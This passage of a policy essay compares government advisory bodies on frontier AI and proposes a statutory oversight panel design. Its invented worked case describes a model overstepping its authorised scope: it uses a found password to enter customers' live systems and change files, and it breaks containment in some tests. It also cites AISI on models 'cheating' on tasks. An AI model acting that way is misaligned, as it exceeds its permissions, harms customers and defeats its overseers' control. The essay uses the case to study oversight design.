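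Parliament could, by statute, protect the British institute's director from dismissal and give staff a right to publish. Congress could make CAISI harder to close, but after the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC it probably couldn't protect the director of a centre inside the Commerce Department from dismissal.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The United States has a statutory adviser on AI, the National AI Advisory Committee. An act that became law in January 2021 required the commerce secretary to set up the committee to advise the president, with members from universities, companies, non-profit organisations and federal laboratories. The act also exempted it from the two-year expiry that applies to most federal advisory committees. The commerce secretary appoints the members, and the act doesn't limit the secretary's power to remove them.

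The committee started work in 2022. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, it was discussing recommendations for his administration. It appears not to have met in public since. If so, it is now like the Office of Technology Assessment, which no longer operates even though the law that created it is still in force.

The act requires the committee to report at least every three years, so anyone can eventually notice a missing report, but it provides no remedy for one. The government probably also has to respond to the committee's public reports, as it does for other presidential advisory committees, but the government currently has no new advice to respond to.

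### An advisory panel that states its limits

In March 2026 Britain's Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, held the first meeting of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel has an independent chair, Jeni Tennison, and 14 other members, and ministers attend its meetings, according to the service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. The panel has no statutory basis. Neil Lawrence, a member, was interim chair of the CDEI board that the same department closed without warning in 2023.

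In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), Tennison wrote that the panel is "not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. She added that its members lack deep expertise in some subjects and can't represent everyone affected by AI in public services.

The panel has advised teams working on AI tutoring and on Gov Voice, a tool for public services. A department could easily mention that advice in a way that sounded like approval, and readers could take the panel's silence about a flaw as reassurance. Critics can quote Tennison's statement to counter either impression. The British testing institute similarly says that it doesn't aim to declare any model safe.

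Stating limits doesn't make the panel more independent. It is a pilot that the Government Digital Service could decline to renew, and the panel has promised a "final independent report" without any legal right to publish one. A report that appears on time and contains some criticism would be better evidence of actual independence than anything in the panel's terms.

### The bodies compared

The table describes legal rights, so "none" under publication or access means no law guarantees it, even if the body publishes often or has substantial access in practice.

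| Body | Founding instrument | Removal of members or leaders | Own-initiative power | Publication right | Duty to respond | Access to restricted information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | No rule in the resolution | Yes, through thematic briefs | Yes, it issues its own reports | None | None |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government commission and agreed procedures | No legal protection for the chair | Chair decides the content, within the commission | Chair has the final say on text, but no statute guarantees publication | None | None |
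| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | Department can reorganise it | Chooses tests, within ministers' priorities | None | None | By agreement with developers |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department decision | Department can replace its leaders | Chooses tests, within the secretary's priorities | None | None | By agreement with developers |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Act of Congress | Act sets no limits | Yes, on subjects in the act | Open meetings and papers, with exceptions | Probably, to Congress within a year | No special right |
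| GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel | Government Digital Service decision | No legal protection | Helps to choose its priorities | None, though it plans a final report | None | No legal right |

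## Designing an advisory body on frontier AI risk

None of the AI bodies that existed in late 2026 combined secure legal independence with its own publication right, a legal right to developers' records and a host that had to answer its advice. The argument for creating such a body has five steps:

1. Ministers, legislators and voters can't check claims about frontier AI themselves, so they have to rely on experts who can.
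2. They have reason to discount those experts if a host with an interest in the answer controls them.
3. In other fields, legal protections have made it harder for hosts to bury or ignore unwelcome advice.
4. The same protections would work for frontier AI.
5. Governments should therefore write them into law.

People outside the field depend on experts even more for AI than for climate or drugs, and governments have a stake in what those experts conclude because they want the growth and military advantage that AI may bring. In other fields, statutes have kept advisory bodies in existence and got their reports published, but have often failed to protect members or change expensive decisions. The most doubtful claim is that the same protections would work for AI, because the evidence, the experts and the pace of change all differ.

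### Developers hold the evidence

The Office for Budget Responsibility depends on confidential plans held by the Treasury, which is also its host department, so one law could settle both its independence and its access to those plans. An advisory body on frontier AI would depend on developers for information as well as on a host department, so a law that made it independent of its minister would leave the developers' influence in place.

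In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, though it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text and would redact only confidential information.

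A legal right of access would weaken this leverage, because the body wouldn't need an invitation. But developers might then volunteer less and put less in writing. A law could require them to keep automatic logs of their agents' actions, which are harder to avoid creating than memos, but it couldn't make them cooperate willingly. The METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had noticed gaps. An adviser that relied entirely on legal demands might get only what it asked for, so it should ask informally first and keep the legal power in reserve.

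The power would also apply only within the UK's jurisdiction. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the most advanced models come mainly from American and Chinese companies outside that jurisdiction. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that in autumn 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

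A country could make advisers' access to a model a condition of selling it there. That would work best in a large market, and it wouldn't cover a model that a foreign company uses only internally. Advisers don't need permission to test models that anyone can download.

Published details can also help attackers, and both hazardous details and trade secrets are hard to separate from the evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Whoever settles disputes over redaction therefore needs technical help and independence from both the host and the developer.

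### AI has no carbon budget

Advisers on AI have no legal standard for judging policy comparable to Britain's carbon budgets. The Commons committee put the lack of definitions for harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in British safeguards. It also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

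People who want limits on frontier AI have had trouble saying what those limits should be. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that their statement didn't specify the lines.

Without a measure, a duty to respond is less useful, because a minister can answer almost any warning by saying the risk is acceptable. One remedy is to make the government define "acceptable" first. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the US government hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards. An adviser could then report which frameworks fall short. The Commons committee wants ministers to set the limits because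 they answer to Parliament. This would also mean that the experts do not decide how much risk is acceptable.

Until such limits exist, an adviser can check whether agents stay within the instructions their developers gave them. A company that gives an agent a task normally says which systems it may use, so anyone with the logs can check whether it went further. Developers can evade this standard fairly easily by authorising an agent to do whatever the job needs, since the agent will then rarely exceed its scope.

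### Experts with ties to developers

Many of the people who can spot problems in an agent's logs learned to do so at a developer, or at a nonprofit that depends on developers for access. Banning all such ties would leave a panel short of the skill it most needs, but having no restrictions would let companies assess themselves.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's input on the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose limiting industry's role without excluding it. A central committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would be supported by four working groups of the same size. Up to three people in each working group could have industry ties, because the group needs up-to-date information. Companies would also have a separate advisory council. Morse and colleagues argue that people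 in industry have "unparalleled information" on what AI can do and may share it more readily at regular meetings.

Their rule allows former employees to join the central committee, which is sensible because there are so few candidates. But their definition of a tie covers jobs and consulting fees and doesn't mention shares. Someone who left a developer three years ago and kept her shares could have more at stake than a current consultant, particularly as some developers are considering stock market listings at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A national body should also ban members from holding shares in developers.

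California offers some evidence that a government can find experts without current jobs at developers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four people who advised on the state's AI recommendations that November. Three were professors. The fourth, Jason Goldman, had been an early product leader at Google and sat on a nonprofit's board. Three of the four had also worked for or advised the federal government. The article doesn't give their financial interests, and job titles alone can't establish that they were independent of developers.

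The members of a panel free of company money can still all belong to one school of thought. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter calling for international oversight of AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign it. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A government that appointed only people from one camp, however honest and distinguished, could largely predict their conclusions.

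Appointing people from both camps would help, though equal numbers could give a fringe view more weight than it deserves. Published dissents would let readers see where members disagree. A panel could also ask each member for dated, numerical forecasts, such as the chance that a developer will report an AI agent attacking an outside company within six months, and later publish scores for their accuracy. Within a few years, readers would have some evidence of whose judgement to trust, but only weak evidence on catastrophes, which nobody can forecast often enough to build up a record.

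### Annual reports and four-month doublings

Researchers often describe an AI system's ability by the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A 2026 reading by the AI Security Institute suggests that this length doubles about every four months. If so, after $m$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{m/4}$$

An annual reporting cycle contains three doublings, so the length grows eightfold. The table applies the formula to delays that real advisory bodies and their hosts have had or allowed:

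| Time elapsed | Growth in task length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | The EU AI Office's basic deadline for deciding on an alert |
| 10 weeks | 1.5 times | The UN panel's brief after the Hugging Face attack |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | The British government's reply to its climate advisers |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | A half-yearly report |
| 12 months | 8 times | An annual report |
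| 18 months | 23 times | The US nuclear safety board's procedure after an initial rejection |

The evidence in an annual report is usually more than a year old by the time the next report appears. If the advisory body stops collecting evidence two months before publication, that evidence will be 14 months old. In those 14 months, models could go from finishing one-hour tasks to finishing 11-hour tasks.

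These figures depend on the trend continuing. If the doubling took seven months, task length would grow about 3.3 times in a year. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 that it remained "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports. The letter also warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves without people may appear only once the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. An advisory body that waits for clear signs before it calls a meeting could therefore act too late.

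According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI published the letter the next day because Burnham asked it to. This was much faster than most statutory procedures. But Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI safety and wanted people to hear the letter's warning, so this case doesn't show what would happen to an unwelcome letter.

An advisory body can put slow-changing findings in an annual report, update its measurements every three months, and send urgent notices in between. The success rate of one model's attacks may be out of date within months, but a finding that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems could stay true for years.

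Urgent notices will produce false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the leads a body receives concern a serious danger, and that a quick check flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. For every 1,000 leads, the check would raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of alarms would be true. An urgent notice should therefore recommend steps that the host can easily reverse, such as a suspension for a few weeks.

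### Existing proposals

Morse and colleagues designed their UN panel partly for speed. Each working group would publish a report and then an update six months later, and could issue extra reports on topics its chair chose. They also wanted governments involved because they thought member states' support would increase a report's publicity and its effect on policy. A council of 40 states would approve the annual report by a two-thirds majority, and could change its wording by the same margin. They preferred this to the IPCC's consensus approval because a single objecting government couldn't delay approval.

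But if all 40 states voted, 14 of them could refuse to approve the report. The working groups' drafts would already be public, so a refusal wouldn't hide the evidence. This veto would still be a serious weakness in a national version, where a governing party might control the vote.

The October letter had about 400 signatories from 34 countries. They wanted companies to start by isolating from outside networks any models that can carry out cyberattacks, and they wanted governments to set up an international body. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), the body would set standards for running such models online, based on the principle that a model's freedom should depend on how well people can predict whether its actions will cause a security breach. The body would also keep a register of containment failures, eventually open to the public, so that others could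 learn from them.

The signatories wanted a formal body because they considered voluntary commitments inadequate. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them as conceding that some incidents came from "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This makes their proposal less dependent on one school of thought, because a register would be useful whether incidents came from a careless company or a model with the wrong goals. But a body that sets binding standards would be a regulator, and the governments of the leading developers would have to accept it.

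British proposals disagree mostly about whether AISI should become the regulator. In one version of its proposal, the campaign group ControlAI would give AISI the power to enforce safety standards. In another, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, it proposes a national regulator with a separate scientific advisory group. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. That is plausible, since companies have more reason to be guarded with officials who can fine them. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to obtain models and relies on companies' goodwill.

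Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause training or stop a release. This division of work is a good answer to the objection that an adviser duplicates a regulator. A second testing laboratory, however, would duplicate AISI's work. AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and competes with developers for staff. Britain would do better to establish AISI in law than to build a second laboratory.

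American proposals have concentrated on evaluating companies. The California recommendations call for independent testing throughout a model's development, mandatory incident reports and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) records a House bill on frontier risk and independent evaluation, introduced in July. A developer has also asked for some of this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that governments need to see how frontier capabilities are evolving. OpenAI published the blueprint in the week its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), so it was also trying to influence rules that would apply to it.

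### An illustrative design

A national panel could combine the features that worked elsewhere with extra rules for developers. The numbers and deadlines below are illustrative, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Feature | Illustrative rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of parliament and a five-year budget | Closure or cuts after an unwelcome report |
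| Members | 15 people, chosen by a cross-party committee for one six-year term, who stay until a successor arrives | Pressure over reappointment, and vacancies that stop the panel working |
| Removal | Only for misconduct, incapacity or breaking the rules on interests | Dismissal of critics |
| Ties to developers | No current job, contract or shares; at most four members who worked for a developer in the past five years | Capture by industry |
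| Staff | The panel runs the national testing laboratory | Dependence on the host or developers for analysis |
| Access | A right to the records and models of any developer that sells in the country, which a court can enforce | Developers' power to refuse |
| Advice | An annual report, quarterly updates and urgent notices | Slowness |
| Response | The minister accepts or rejects each recommendation with reasons, within 60 days, or seven for an urgent notice | Silence and vague replies |
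| Publication | The panel publishes, after a judge with a technical adviser rules on redactions | Suppression, and the release of dangerous details |

The panel would remain an adviser. It could ask a court to enforce a demand for records, but only the minister or the regulator could restrict a model. In Britain, this design would mean moving AISI out of its department and placing it under the panel.

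### A model exceeds its authorised scope

The following case is invented, but AISI has studied this kind of behaviour. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), AISI describes a model as "cheating" when it goes beyond its task or breaks the rules it was given, and suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Suppose a developer uses a new model to repair its customers' software, but authorises it to work only on copies of their systems. On day 0, an employee gives the panel confidential logs showing the model finding a password, entering a customer's live system and changing a file.

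On day 1, two of the 15 members stand aside, one because she used to work for the developer and the other because the developer funds his university laboratory. The panel demands the full logs and use of the model by day 4. It words the demand broadly so the developer can't tell which log the employee passed on. This matters because former employees told the Commons committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns.

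The developer complies on day 4. The panel's staff then give the model 200 similar tasks on an isolated network, and it leaves the authorised system in nine of them (4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%). The developer runs 1,000 such tasks a day. If they resemble the test tasks, the model is entering about 45 live systems a day without permission.

All 13 remaining members may read the evidence in a secure room. An urgent notice needs seven votes, and nine members vote for it on day 6. The other four believe that the developer left passwords where the model could find them, and that removing the passwords would solve the problem. The panel attaches their view to the notice because their remedy would be cheaper.

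**Urgent notice.** On day 7 the notice goes to the minister, the regulator and the chair of the cross-party committee. It recommends keeping the model out of live customer systems until it completes 600 test tasks without a breach. The number comes from a standard approximation: if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. For 600 trials, that is 0.5%. The panel makes the recommendation conditional on ministers wanting a rate that low, and leaves them to say so if they would accept a higher one. It also recommends that every other developer check for the same fault within a month.

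**Host's response.** A cooperative minister asks the regulator to act, and the regulator suspends the model's access on day 9. Between the notice and the suspension, the model enters about 90 more live systems. The minister has to answer both recommendations by day 14. She accepts the first but rejects the one-month check because small companies couldn't finish it in time, and gives them two months instead. Both answers satisfy the duty because she gives reasons for each. The same day, a public register shows that the panel has sent an urgent notice, but doesn't name the company.

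**Redaction.** On day 10 the panel sends its draft report to the developer and security officials, who have until day 13 to propose cuts. The developer proposes 12. On day 18 the judge allows four, which cover the customer's name and how the model found the password. She refuses to cut the 4.5% figure, which the developer had called commercially sensitive.

**Publication.** The report comes out on day 21, with the gaps marked and the dissent and the minister's answer attached.

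**Follow-up.** The developer changes how it stores passwords and retrains the model. By day 60 the retrained model has passed 600 tests without a breach, and the regulator lifts the suspension. The panel tests the developer's newest model on day 120. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it could be twice what it was on day 0, so the earlier result might no longer describe what the company is using.

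### The same case with a host that delays

If the minister would rather avoid a dispute with the developer, the access, tests and vote still go ahead, because none of them requires her consent.

| Day | Host that cooperates | Host that delays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Receives the urgent notice | Receives the urgent notice |
| 9 | Regulator suspends access to live systems | Nothing happens |
| 14 | Answers each recommendation with reasons | Replies that she will "consider the matter carefully"; the register records that no valid answer has arrived |
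| 18 | Judge rules on redactions | Officials ask for another month; the judge grants it only for the passages in dispute |
| 21 | Report published | Report published, with those passages blacked out |
| 22 | Suspension continues | Developer suspends access itself, after customers complain |
| 60 | Model passes its tests and the suspension ends | Panel reports that the minister still hasn't answered |

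Under the minister who delays, the model enters about 675 more live systems between the notice and the suspension, compared with about 90 under the cooperative minister. The law limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. If the delaying minister had also controlled publication, she could have withheld the report for months. Britain's Russia report took nine months to appear. After that long, models could do tasks nearly five times as long, and the developer would probably have replaced the suspended model.

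The result also depends on customers being at risk. If the model had broken rules only inside the developer's own systems, publication might not have led to any complaints. The panel could then have recorded the minister's failure to respond and repeated its warning, but the model would have kept running.

A foreign developer could cause a similar problem on day 4 by refusing to hand anything over. A domestic court order might have no practical effect on a company with no staff or sales in the country. The panel would then have only the employee's logs and any version of the model it could buy. It could still send a notice reporting that the logs appeared genuine, what breach rate it found in tests on the public version, and that it hadn't been able to examine the internal model. A minister would have good reason to take this seriously, but she would have much less evidence to show the developer's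 government when asking it to act.
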